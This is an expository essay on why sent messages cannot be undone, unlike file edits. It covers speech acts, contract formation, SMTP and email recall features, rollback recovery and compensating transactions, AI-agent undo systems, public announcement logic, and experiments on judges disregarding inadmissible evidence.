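# Why sent messages cannot be taken back, and the commitments they create

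## How sending a message differs from editing a file

An action is irreversible when nobody can fully undo its effects. Sending a message is harder to reverse than most work on a computer. Someone who overwrites a paragraph in a file can usually restore the old one. Someone who sends a mistaken email cannot erase its contents from the recipient's memory, and may also have made a promise, closed a deal or given away a secret. Letter writers have always faced this problem, and it now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to act, because they edit files and send email through the same mechanism.

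### How an AI agent acts

Such an agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses the word "agent" only for systems that carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, such as file writes and sent messages, and excludes models that only chat or reason. The model requests these actions and other code carries them out, as described in *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models. A developer gives the model a list of tools and specifies the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Code on the developer's machines or Anthropic's executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces either another request or a final answer.

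The arguments for a file edit might be the file's location, the old text and the new text. For an email, they might be an address, a subject line and a body. Both requests are a few lines of structured text, and both are harmless until other code executes them, because that code can still discard them. They differ in what happens after execution.

Suppose that a firm uses an AI agent to buy parts. A supplier has quoted a price, and the agent sends the supplier this email:

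> We accept your quote for 400 units at €18. The deposit will reach you on Friday. We had budgeted €21.

The firm here is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent, human or artificial, acts. A party makes an offer when it shows that it is willing to make a bargain, in a way that justifies the other side in thinking that its agreement will complete the bargain. That agreement is the acceptance. Davis's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law* takes this definition of an offer from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a widely used summary of American contract law. Not every price quote is an offer, but we assume here that this one was.

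In the email's first sentence, the firm then accepts an offer worth €7,200. In the second, it promises to pay by a certain day. In the third, it tells the supplier that it had set aside €8,400, so it could have paid €1,200 more. The price of this order stays the same, but the supplier now has a good idea of what to ask next time.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it would take to undo them. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that performing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was. In symbols, exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, where "id" stands for the operation that changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible in this sense, because one can delete it. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action brings the world into a state that is acceptable given what the user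 now wants: a traveller cancels a booked ticket and pays a fee. It is irreversible if no such further action exists or if the cost is prohibitive, as when someone deletes unique data without a backup. (The scheme has a fourth class, for actions such as reading a file that leave the outside world unchanged.)

The idea of compensation comes from database engineering. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) described a transaction as a group of changes that a system carries out completely or not at all, and traced the concept to contract law, where a deal binds all the parties or none. He called an action "real" if nobody can undo it, such as an operation on a cash dispenser. He also wrote that once a transaction has gone through, only further transactions can alter its effects, so a firm that has underpaid someone makes a second payment for the difference. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem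 (1987) applied this to long jobs. They split a job into a sequence of smaller transactions, and if the sequence stops partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part already done.

According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a compensating transaction guarantees only that the database ends in a consistent state, which may differ from the state it would have reached if the original transaction had never run.

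File edits can usually be undone. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, Gray explained that a word processor can step backwards because it keeps a journal of every change and preserves the old values. A drill has no such record of the metal it removes, so drilling can't be undone this way.

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on circumstances that the definitions leave out. *POLAR* (2026) gives the definition from classical planning, an older branch of AI, in which an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. This doesn't specify who has to perform the sequence, how long they have to do it or what it costs. A backup is useful only until its retention period ends. The ticket is compensable if the fee is €20, but irreversible for most travellers if the fee is €20,000. Some actions can be undone only if another person agrees, even when undoing them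 would be cheap and quick.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, build part of this into a stricter test for AI agents. Exact restoration, on their account, has three requirements:

- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- the principal can write that state back without anyone else's intervention;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The purchasing email fails the second and third requirements as soon as the supplier reads it. A perfect copy of everything the firm knew and owned before it sent the email would satisfy only the first.

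Writers on AI agents nevertheless disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues list it as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) similarly treats a mistaken notification as something a cancellation message can offset. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, their highest class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Neither side bases its answer on measurements, and they disagree largely because they consider different effects. If the supplier has only noted Friday in a calendar, a second email moving the deposit to Monday may repair most of the damage, but it can't make the supplier forget the figure of €21. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule for mixed cases, the effect that is hardest to undo determines the class of the whole action, so one careless sentence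 is enough to make the email irreversible. This rule seems right for an agent that has to decide before sending, since the email's three sentences go out together.

The word "acceptable" raises a further difficulty. Zhai and colleagues define a compensating action as successful if the result suits the user's new instructions, regardless of how it affects the supplier. A correction that satisfies the firm may leave the supplier with 400 units it has already started to make.

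### Three layers of an utterance

In *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin separated three acts that a speaker performs at once, a distinction that helps explain exactly what the email did. The *locutionary act* is saying certain words with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning, promising or accepting. The *perlocutionary act* is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as alarming or persuading someone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin*, a person who says that the ice is thin may be warning a skater, and may thereby persuade the skater to keep off.

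The same words can perform different illocutionary acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. The wording alone does not settle which. "The deposit will reach you on Friday" is worded as a forecast, and it would be one if a bank clerk were reading the date off a screen. But if a buyer said it about its own payment while accepting an offer, the supplier would ordinarily take it as a promise.

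In Austin's scheme, the speaker's commitment is part of the illocutionary act of promising, while the hearer's relief is an effect of it. The firm is committed as soon as it has promised. The supplier's decision to reserve stock or turn another customer away is a consequence of the promise, and it may or may not follow.

Each layer therefore has to be undone in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nobody can take back a punch; the most one can do is apologise and perhaps make amends. A speaker can, however, withdraw a claim, and can be released from a promise if the person who received it agrees. This ends the commitment without changing the past. The firm's promise about Friday is therefore in one respect easier to undo than a punch or the deletion of a file with no backup, because the supplier can release the firm just by agreeing to, though only the supplier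 can do so.

The sentence about the budget, by contrast, is an assertion, which the firm can withdraw whenever it likes without asking anyone. Withdrawing it achieves very little, because the supplier still knows the figure even though the firm no longer vouches for it.

### The same words in a private draft

Suppose the agent instead types the same three sentences into a draft that only the firm can open. The agent's request differs only in the name of the tool and the lack of an address, but the firm has accepted nothing. In the Restatement's terms, which Davis quotes, a contract needs a "manifestation of mutual assent", and the supplier cannot see any assent in a hidden draft. LibreTexts' *The Offer* concludes from the Restatement's definition of an offer that the person making it must communicate it. The firm has made no promise either, because nobody has received one, and the €21 figure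 is still private. If the agent deletes the draft, no one outside the firm has lost or learned anything.

*Task-State Governance* accordingly lists clearing a draft text field among fully reversible actions. This slightly overstates the case, since the text can be restored only if something has saved it. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor, which allows formatting. The tests cannot rank the browsers, because they used only two drafts per condition with one repeat, and the browsers ran under different set-ups. They do show that a lost draft may not be recoverable. At worst, though, the firm has to write the draft again.

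### Where the contrast is less clean

Although a shared document is a file, an agent's edit to it can be hard to undo fully, because people may read it first. Suppose the agent adds the €21 figure to a planning document and two colleagues read it before it is removed. Restoring yesterday's version removes the figure from the page, but the colleagues still know it. If one of them is about to telephone the supplier, the edit has already had the effect of a message. Restoring an earlier version can also erase later changes. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then added a legitimate change in a different paragraph. Restoring the whole earlier version erased the later change in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later change in all four. Where both changes fell on the same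 line, the merge left the file unchanged.

Editing a shared document is almost the same as sending a message if the supplier also has access to the document. Typing "We accept your quote" where the supplier will read it and take it as an answer can amount to accepting the quote. The difference depends on whether the change reaches someone outside the principal's control, and the tool's name is only a rough guide to that.

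Deleting the only copy of a file involves no audience and no commitment, but it may also be final, and Zhai and colleagues use it as a standard example of an irreversible action. Unlike a sent message, the file is lost because the information needed to restore it no longer exists, and a copy made a minute earlier would have made the deletion reversible. Waghmare and Sufi allow for this in their scheme, where a confirmed copy of the earlier state can lower the class of an action on a private file. They make no such allowance for disclosure. Rollback, the return of a system to an earlier state, cannot erase what the supplier remembers, however many copies of its email the firm keeps.

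The last case is an email that arrives but that nobody opens. Austin held that a speaker has not warned an audience unless it hears the words and takes them in a certain sense, and he called this understanding *uptake*. His view implies that the firm has tried to make a promise in the purchasing email but has not yet succeeded. The unopened email resembles the draft in its effects on people, since the supplier has learned nothing about the budget and has not acted on anything.

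A sent email differs from a draft in who decides what happens next. The firm can open, change or delete its draft at any time. Once the firm sends the email, the supplier decides when to read it, and the firm may never find out when that happens. Contract law may also treat an acceptance as effective before anyone has read it. An unopened email can have practical effects too. If the supplier's order software scans incoming mail and automatically reserves 400 units, the firm's acceptance has changed what the supplier does even though no person has read it. Austin, who wrote about human audiences, did not say whether the software's processing of the email would count as uptake.

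## What recall functions and rollback can undo

The firm loses control of its email before anyone at the supplier reads it. Email providers' "undo send" and "recall" functions either delay sending the message for a few seconds or try to delete copies afterwards.

### From the send button to the supplier's mailbox

When the purchasing agent sends the email, the firm's mail server contacts the supplier's server, and the two exchange short commands and replies. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), which engineers usually cite as RFC 5321, specifies these commands. The firm's server identifies itself, gives the return address with MAIL and names the recipient with RCPT. It announces the text with DATA, transmits it, and marks the end with a line containing only a full stop. If the supplier's server accepts the message, it replies with the code 250.

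That reply, a three-digit number, transfers responsibility for the message to the supplier's server, which must then deliver it, pass it on to another server or report that delivery failed. Before the text goes out, the firm's server can still cancel with the command RSET, which makes the supplier's server discard what it has stored. Once the supplier's server has acknowledged the end of the text, RSET has no effect. The remaining commands check an address, expand a mailing list, request help, do nothing or close the connection, and none of them withdraws an accepted message. The firm therefore loses the power to stop its email once the supplier's server sends that reply, often within seconds of the agent's request.

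Sometimes the connection breaks after the full stop but before the reply arrives, and the firm's server cannot tell whether the supplier has the message. Klensin recommends waiting at least ten minutes for the reply, because a server that gives up too early and resends will typically deliver the message twice. AI agents have the same difficulty with remote tools. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error from a web service does not by itself prove that the action had no effect. If the purchasing agent gets an error from its email tool and tries again, the supplier may receive two orders for 400 units.

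### Undo send, recall and "delete for everyone"

Gmail's Undo button works by delaying the email. The sender can choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. *How Does “Undo Send” Work?*, an article on the technology advice site Ask Leo!, explains that Gmail sends nothing until the delay ends, so "delay send" would be a better name. If someone at the firm presses Undo in time, the email becomes a draft again and the supplier learns nothing. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* tells the university's Gmail users that they cannot recall a message after the delay ends.

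Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service for organisations, can remove a message after delivery. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that when the sender requests a recall in Outlook, software on Microsoft's servers deletes the original from the recipients' mailboxes, and the sender receives a link to a report of the results. This works because Microsoft runs both the sender's and the recipients' mailboxes. Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall* gives a default maximum message age of 365 days, and by default Exchange does not notify recipients of the deletion. Exchange can also delete messages that recipients have already read, unless an administrator turns this off.

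An older version of Microsoft's recall function worked only on unread messages, and only if the recipient used Outlook for Windows. According to the IT news site Petri, Microsoft put that version's average success rate at about 50%. Microsoft also said that the new version was more than twice as effective in internal tests. The two figures cannot both be success rates for the same messages, since more than twice 50% is over 100%.

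Even a successful recall removes only the copy in the mailbox. *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2023) warns that the recipient may have read or printed the message before the recall, and that Exchange keeps a copy for legal searches if the mailbox is under a retention or litigation hold.

The function would not originally have reached the supplier either. Microsoft excluded recipients outside the sender's organisation, for privacy and legal reasons. It also excluded mailboxes on an organisation's own servers. In 2026 it planned to relax the restriction on outside recipients. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* describes how an organisation can list trusted outsiders, who may then recall messages they have sent to its users. Microsoft expected to finish the rollout by early September. The firm could use this function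 only if the supplier had already agreed to let the firm delete mail from the supplier's mailboxes.

WhatsApp and Signal depend on the recipient's app to carry out a deletion. When WhatsApp introduced the function, Fortune (2017) reported that senders had seven minutes to delete a message and that both people needed the latest version of the app. WhatsApp later extended the limit to an hour and, in August 2022, to two days, according to the technology site Pocket-lint. The recipient sees a notice that the sender has deleted a message. Dealism's *how to delete whatsapp messages (for everyone or just you)*, a software vendor's guide, adds that photos may remain in an iPhone's photo library and that WhatsApp does not tell the sender if a deletion fails.

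Signal's *Delete for everyone* works only within 24 hours of sending a message, and Signal promises only a "best effort" to delete it from every device that received it. If someone has quoted the message in a reply, the quotation stays. On its page about disappearing messages, which delete themselves after a set time, Signal warns that a recipient who wants a record can photograph the screen with another camera.

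How much these time limits help depends on how quickly people respond. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti et al., 2015) measured reply times in email exchanges between two people. The most common reply time was two minutes. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, but some took so long that the mean was about 19 hours. These figures leave out unanswered emails, and they overstate how long a sender has, because a recipient must read an email before answering it.

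Gmail's longest delay ends well before the most common reply time. An Exchange user who notices a mistake after an hour can still delete the message, but if the recipient was going to reply, they more likely than not already have. The measurements are also old and cover replies written by people. Software that scans incoming orders may respond immediately.

### Why systems delay what they cannot undo

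Gmail's delay is a simple version of a rule from database engineering. Gray's scheme for logging and locking distinguishes three kinds of action. If a transaction fails, the system can ignore an *unprotected* action, such as a change to a temporary file, but must undo a *protected* action, such as an ordinary change to a database. It can do neither with a *real* action, such as dispensing cash, so Gray's rule was to defer real actions until the transaction commits, when the system makes the whole group of changes final.

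Gray listed ordinary message operations as protected, alongside database changes. This makes sense if the transaction system controls delivery, since it can hold a message in its own queue and discard it if the transaction fails. An email to another company's server is closer to cash from a dispenser, which the system can't take back. Gmail holds an email for a fixed number of seconds, during which the sender may notice a mistake, whereas a transaction system following Gray's rule waits until the rest of the work has succeeded.

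### Restoring the sender after the receiver has acted

Restoring one computer after a failure becomes harder if it has sent messages to others. Suppose that the firm's purchasing program and the supplier's stock system each save their state from time to time. Engineers call such a saved state a *checkpoint*. The purchasing program orders 400 units and then crashes:

| Time | Firm's purchasing program | Supplier's stock system |
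|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | | Checkpoint: 1,000 units free |
| 09:00 | Checkpoint: nothing ordered | |
| 09:05 | Sends an order for 400 units | |
| 09:06 | | Reserves 400 units, leaving 600 free |
| 09:07 | Crashes | 600 units free |
| 09:10 | Restarts from 09:00: nothing ordered | 600 units free |

After the restart, the supplier's system has reserved 400 units for an order that the firm's program has no record of sending. The order is now an *orphan message*, meaning that the receiver has a record of receiving it but the sender's restored state has no record of sending it. Unless someone reconciles the two systems, the firm's program may order another 400 units.

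The other choice is to restore the supplier's system as well. Its latest checkpoint before the order is from 08:30, when 1,000 units were free. Neither system then has a record of the order, but the supplier has lost more than half an hour of unrelated work. The rollback may also spread to other programs. If the stock system had sent a warehouse program an instruction at 09:06 to pack the goods, that program's state would depend on an order that no longer exists, so it would have to be rolled back too.

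The stock system's rollback can force the firm's program to roll back further. Suppose the stock system had sent the firm's program a price list at 08:45, and the firm's program had received it before its 09:00 checkpoint. Restoring the stock system to 08:30 erases its record of sending the list. The list is now an orphan as well, so the firm's program has to go back to a checkpoint from before 08:45. In the worst case, each rollback forces another until every program is back at its starting state, which researchers call the *domino effect*.

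The reverse failure is easier to repair. If the supplier's system crashes and restarts from its 08:30 state, the firm's records contain an order that the supplier's records lack, and the firm can resend it from a stored copy.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides recovery methods into those that use only checkpoints and those that also keep a log. A suitable log can prevent the cascade of rollbacks. The firm's program restarts from 09:00 and uses the log to repeat exactly what it did before the crash, until it reaches the point where it sent the order. If it sends the order again, the supplier's system recognises the order number and ignores the duplicate. The two records then agree again, and the supplier doesn't have to roll back.

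None of this works if the receiver is a person, because a sales manager cannot be returned to their state at 08:30. Researchers use the term "outside world" for everything that cannot be rolled back, such as a printer. Before a program sends anything to the outside world, the recovery system has to ensure that it will never need to return the program to a state from before the output. This is called the *output-commit problem*. The usual solution is to save a checkpoint or the necessary log entries before releasing the output, which causes some delay. This keeps the sender's records consistent with what it has sent, but it does not check whether the message should be sent, so it would not stop the sentence about the €21 budget.

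AI agents make the log-based method less reliable, because a language model given the same situation twice may act differently. *ACRFence* (2026) treats the fact that agent checkpoints cannot undo outside effects as a case of the output-commit problem. In its experiments, restored agents produced different tool calls, which got past duplicate detection designed for programs that repeat their actions exactly. A restored purchasing agent might order 380 units the second time, and the supplier could reasonably treat this as a new order. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports that restoring a checkpoint can also erase the agent's record of an action but not its outside effects, so the agent may repeat the action.

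### Sagas and compensating actions

Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas run their compensating actions in reverse order. If each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating action *C*ᵢ and the job stops after step *j*, the full sequence is:

> *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Gray described a similar practice in bookkeeping, where accountants never alter an entry. They mark the mistake and add a compensating entry, so the books remain a complete history.

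*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Cancelling the reservations compensates for the first three steps, though the hotel may charge a fee. The agent has no comparable way to undo the email. It can send a correction, but the traveller may already have told the family when to come to the airport.

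Garcia-Molina and Salem knowingly let other transactions see and act on the results of each step while the saga was still running, and made no attempt to notify or stop those that had used a result the system later offset. Compensation can also fail, for instance if the hotel refuses the cancellation. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* notes that compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and may not reverse every external consequence.

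### How undo systems for AI agents treat outgoing messages

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on AI agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Such a mechanism may cover only files. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, which logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes and reverses the latest operation on command. The log can miss changes made by other programs that the agent runs, so OpenDev also saves a hidden copy of the project at each step that changes files. Neither the log nor the copies can recall an email that the agent has sent.

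Another group of systems adapts the saga. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a job and runs them in reverse if the job fails, while STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a dedicated undo agent. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) requires that rollback or compensation leave no invalid side effects after a failed task, which is impossible for an email that someone has already read.

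Several systems from 2026 therefore follow Gray's rule and hold messages back. In *CoAgent* (2026), which coordinates several agents working at once, each tool normally comes with a script that reverses its action. Before acting, the tool saves whatever the script will need. Sending external mail and making payments have no such script, so the system refuses these calls until every agent earlier in its ordering has committed its work.

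*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's file changes in a private copy of the workspace and queues its outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the file changes and messages together and either releases or discards them. It also tracks where information came from. In one example, an agent reads a log file containing a secret access key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key may miss a paraphrase, but Cordon has recorded that the message derives from the secret file. If the firm had marked its budget as secret, such a check could stop the email that mentions €21.

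Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that would lead an unprotected agent to break a rule, for example by leaking a secret or deleting many files. Cordon stopped all 45 before the harmful step took effect. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other five only afterwards. Chen and colleagues built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, which makes the result less impressive. In a separate test of recovery from bad steps, rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds and the work resumed correctly in all 15 checks. That speed applies to files and other local state, but once Cordon has released a message, it can only record the release and leave any compensation to a later action.

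Mohammadi and colleagues measured more directly what happens to email. Their system, Atomix, lets an agent make reversible bookings immediately but holds its emails and tells the agent only that they are queued. They interrupted tasks in five ways: a tool failed, a tool timed out, the agent abandoned one of several parallel plans, information the agent had relied on changed, or a final check rejected the task. They ran 100 trials of each, and the agent should not have sent any of the 500 emails.

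| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classed | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

The saga failed in four of the five situations because the email had already gone out when it began to compensate. Restoring a checkpoint failed after tool failures and timeouts because the agent repeated its work and sent the email again. In a matching set of trials where the agent was supposed to send the emails, every method delivered all 500, so Atomix did not reach zero by blocking everything.

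Restoring checkpoints did much better when measured by completed tasks. In a simulated retail customer-service test where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 57% of tasks cleanly and the checkpoint method 53%. With 30 tasks each, that difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who compared the two methods only by completed tasks could easily overlook the emails sent by mistake.

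Atomix sent nothing by mistake in 500 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.74%. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods. Two other methods that hold messages back also sent nothing by mistake, though they needed more code for each tool. Atomix protects only the messages that pass through it and that a developer has correctly marked as irreversible, and the 300 mistaken emails show how important that marking is. It also leaves judgements about content to other software, so if the purchase succeeded, Atomix alone would release the acceptance, the promise and the budget figure together.

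Holding an email until the end of a task also prevents the agent from using the reply to complete that task. In Atomix, the agent has to finish all its reading and acting before the email is sent. A negotiation that takes five emails therefore needs at least five separate commitments, and each message can no longer be taken back by the time the agent sees the reply. Even when two emails belong together, the system may send the first and then fail to send the second.

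*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes changing the outside services instead, so that they either treat an agent's changes as tentative until the agent confirms them or provide a way to compensate for them. A hotel can make a booking tentative by holding the room for an hour. For email, the supplier's server would have to accept the message but hide it from the supplier until the firm confirmed it. RFC 5321 has no command for that, and to the supplier, a hidden email would be no different from one the firm had not yet sent.

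## Why disclosed information cannot be taken back

Even if the firm could delete every copy of the purchasing email, a supplier that had read it would still know about the €21 budget. Logicians have a simple model of how a message changes what people know, and it helps explain why deleting the message later doesn't undo that change.

### How a message changes what its reader knows

The model represents a person's knowledge as the set of situations that are possible as far as that person can tell. Someone knows a fact if it holds in every situation in the set. Suppose that before reading the email, the supplier thinks the firm's budget is a whole number of euros per unit from €15 to €21, which gives seven possible situations. The sentence about the budget rules out six of them, so the supplier now knows the figure.

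The computer scientist Jan Plaza introduced a logic of such changes in 1989, now called public announcement logic. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), *W* is the set of situations before an announcement *F*, and *W*[*F*!] is the set afterwards:

> *W*[*F*!] = { *v* ∈ *W* : *F* is true in *v* }

The announcement keeps the situations in which *F* is true and discards the rest. A second announcement, *G*, can only discard more:

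> *W*[*F*!][*G*!] ⊆ *W*[*F*!] ⊆ *W*

The set of possibilities can shrink but never grow. If the firm deletes the email from the supplier's mailbox, the supplier may learn that the email is gone, but the six other budgets do not become possible again. Writing "Please disregard the budget figure" does not make them possible again either.

This holds for plain facts about the world, but not always for statements about what people know. "Our budget is €21 and you don't know it" may be true when the firm writes it, but it becomes false when the supplier reads it.

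The model also assumes that announcements are true and that everyone believes them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls unrealistic in many everyday situations. If a supplier suspected that the €21 was a bluff, it would think that figure more likely than before but would not rule out the others, and the firm might undo some of the effect by naming a different budget.

The model also does not allow for forgetting, because it never restores a discarded situation. A real sales manager may have forgotten the figure by the autumn, unless the email is still in the mailbox to remind them. Deleting a message can therefore be worthwhile even after someone has read it, since this removes the exact wording and a copy that the reader could forward or produce as proof.

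### What the supplier does with the figure

An example shows how the figure could affect the supplier's next quote. Suppose each unit costs the supplier €14 to make, and the supplier considers the seven budgets equally likely. It makes one quote per order, and the firm accepts if the price is within its budget. At a price of *p* euros, the chance of a sale is (22 − *p*)/7, so the expected profit per unit is (*p* − 14)(22 − *p*)/7. This is highest at €18, the price the supplier originally quoted.

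The acceptance also reveals something, because it shows that the budget is at least €18. If the firm's budget stays the same for the next order, the supplier's best quote depends on how much of the email it has read:

| What the supplier has read | Budgets still possible | Best quote | Expected profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €15 to €21 | €18 | €2.29 |
| The acceptance only | €18 to €21 | €18 | €4.00 |
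| The acceptance and the budget | €21 | €21 | €7.00 |

If the supplier knows only that the firm accepted €18, it does best to quote €18 again. Quoting €19 would earn another euro per unit but carry a one-in-four chance of losing the order, which would lower the expected profit to €3.75 per unit. Once the supplier knows the budget, it can ask €21 without that risk, and the firm pays €1,200 more for 400 units. In practice the firm could haggle or go to a competitor, so the disclosure might cost it less.

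The firm can't make the supplier forget its budget, but it can change the budget. If it cuts the next one to €19, the supplier's information is out of date. Changing a leaked password is an almost complete remedy, since the old password no longer works. This approach is much less help to someone whose medical history has leaked.

### When everyone knows that everyone knows

What one person knows and what a group knows together can differ even when every member has the same facts. Plaza (2009), in *Logics of public announcements*, writes *E*α for "everyone knows α". A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end:

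> *C*α = *E*α ∧ *EE*α ∧ *EEE*α ∧ …

Messages that might not arrive are a poor way to create common knowledge. In a standard example, two allied generals on separate hills can win only if they attack at the same time, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. If the first general proposes dawn, he doesn't know whether the proposal arrived. If the second confirms, she doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each further message leaves its sender with the same doubt, so no finite number of messages gives them common knowledge of the time. An announcement at a meeting creates common knowledge immediately, because everyone present can see that everyone else has heard it.

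After the agent sends the purchasing email, the firm doesn't know whether anyone has read the third sentence. Plaza describes a similar case in which Anne receives a letter in a café and Bill leaves the table. When he returns, he knows only that she may have read it. The supplier can exploit the firm's uncertainty by quoting €21 and blaming the price of steel. If the figure had come up at a meeting, the firm would recognise its own budget in the quote and could say that the money was no longer available.

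Trying to take the figure back may make matters worse. A supplier that receives "Please disregard the budget figure" learns that the firm thinks the figure matters, and has less reason to suspect that it was a bluff.

Stating something that everyone already knows can have effects too. Imagine three children with muddy foreheads, each of whom can see the other two foreheads but not their own. They all know that at least one forehead is muddy, but their father says so anyway, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that their own is muddy. If only one child were muddy, that child would see two clean foreheads and answer the first time. Nobody answers, so the children realise that at least two are muddy. If exactly two were muddy, those two would answer the second time. Nobody does, so all three answer the third time. Their father's statement told them nothing new about the mud, but they could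 not have begun this reasoning without it. Officially confirming a leak can have a similar effect on people who have all privately seen the leaked document.

### Judges who tried to disregard what they had learned

The supplier has no reason to ignore the €21 figure, but the law often requires judges to ignore some of what they learn, and they have the training to understand why. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reported experiments with 265 sitting American judges recruited at five judicial conferences.

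The judges read descriptions of invented cases and decided them anonymously. For each case, a control group read only the permitted evidence, while a second group also read information they were legally required to disregard. In most of the cases, the judges in the second group first ruled on whether they could use the extra information. For those cases, the table gives the second group's results only for judges who ruled that they could not use it. Where there was no such ruling, it gives results for the whole group.

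| Information to disregard | Decision | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Judges finding for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of the alleged victim of an assault | Judges convicting | 49.1% | 20.0% |
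| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search had found | Judges finding the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Judges convicting | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The settlement demands are the closest parallel to the budget figure, since both are numbers that come up in a negotiation. Psychologists call their effect *anchoring*. People who estimate an uncertain amount start from whatever number is available and don't move far enough from it. The judges' instructions had included a reminder that settlement talks were not evidence.

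In the case about the lawyer, the plaintiff admitted on tape that he had never asked for the film credit he was suing over. A third of the judges who heard this allowed the tape as evidence. Among all the judges who heard the tape, 10 of 36 (27.8%) found for the plaintiff, still about half the rate in the control group. This count includes every judge who heard the tape because those who excluded it may have differed from the control group in other ways. Some judges seem to have expected that they would have difficulty ignoring the tape. They wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case, and one drew an extra box for that answer and ticked it.

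The judges were much better at disregarding the outcome of the search and the confession. Wistrich and colleagues could not say why. They doubted that judges take constitutional rights more seriously, because judges also value lawyer–client confidentiality. They noted that higher courts are more likely to review these two kinds of decision, and that judges may have rules of thumb for police searches. The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. In the search case, the experiment had an 87.4% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points but only a 20.5% chance of detecting one of 10 points. The result for the fraud convictions was only marginally significant.

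The judges read these cases on paper, and a real trial would give them many more facts to consider. Some judges may also have been able to ignore the information but preferred what they thought was the just outcome. That could explain the acquittals in the assault case, but it explains the settlement results poorly, because it is hard to see why justice would require a lower award to a man who had lost an arm just because his lawyer had asked for little. Jurors also have trouble ignoring information. *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence* reports that jurors who hear inadmissible evidence are more likely to convict, even when the rest of the evidence is the same.

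### The Afghan spreadsheet

In February 2022, a British defence official emailed a spreadsheet outside the government's secure systems. The official was helping to check applications from Afghans who had worked with British forces and wanted to move to Britain. The official believed the file listed about 150 people, but it contained personal data on more than 18,700 applicants, whom the Taliban might punish for helping the British.

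The Ministry of Defence discovered the mistake only in August 2023, after someone posted an extract on Facebook. By then the spreadsheet had been out of its control for 18 months, and it could not find out who had copies or had read them. The ministry went to court because it feared that news of the leak would prompt the Taliban to look for the list. On 1 September the High Court granted a *super-injunction*, an order that forbids people to publish certain information or to reveal that the order exists. The government also set up a secret scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, to bring some of the people at risk to Britain.

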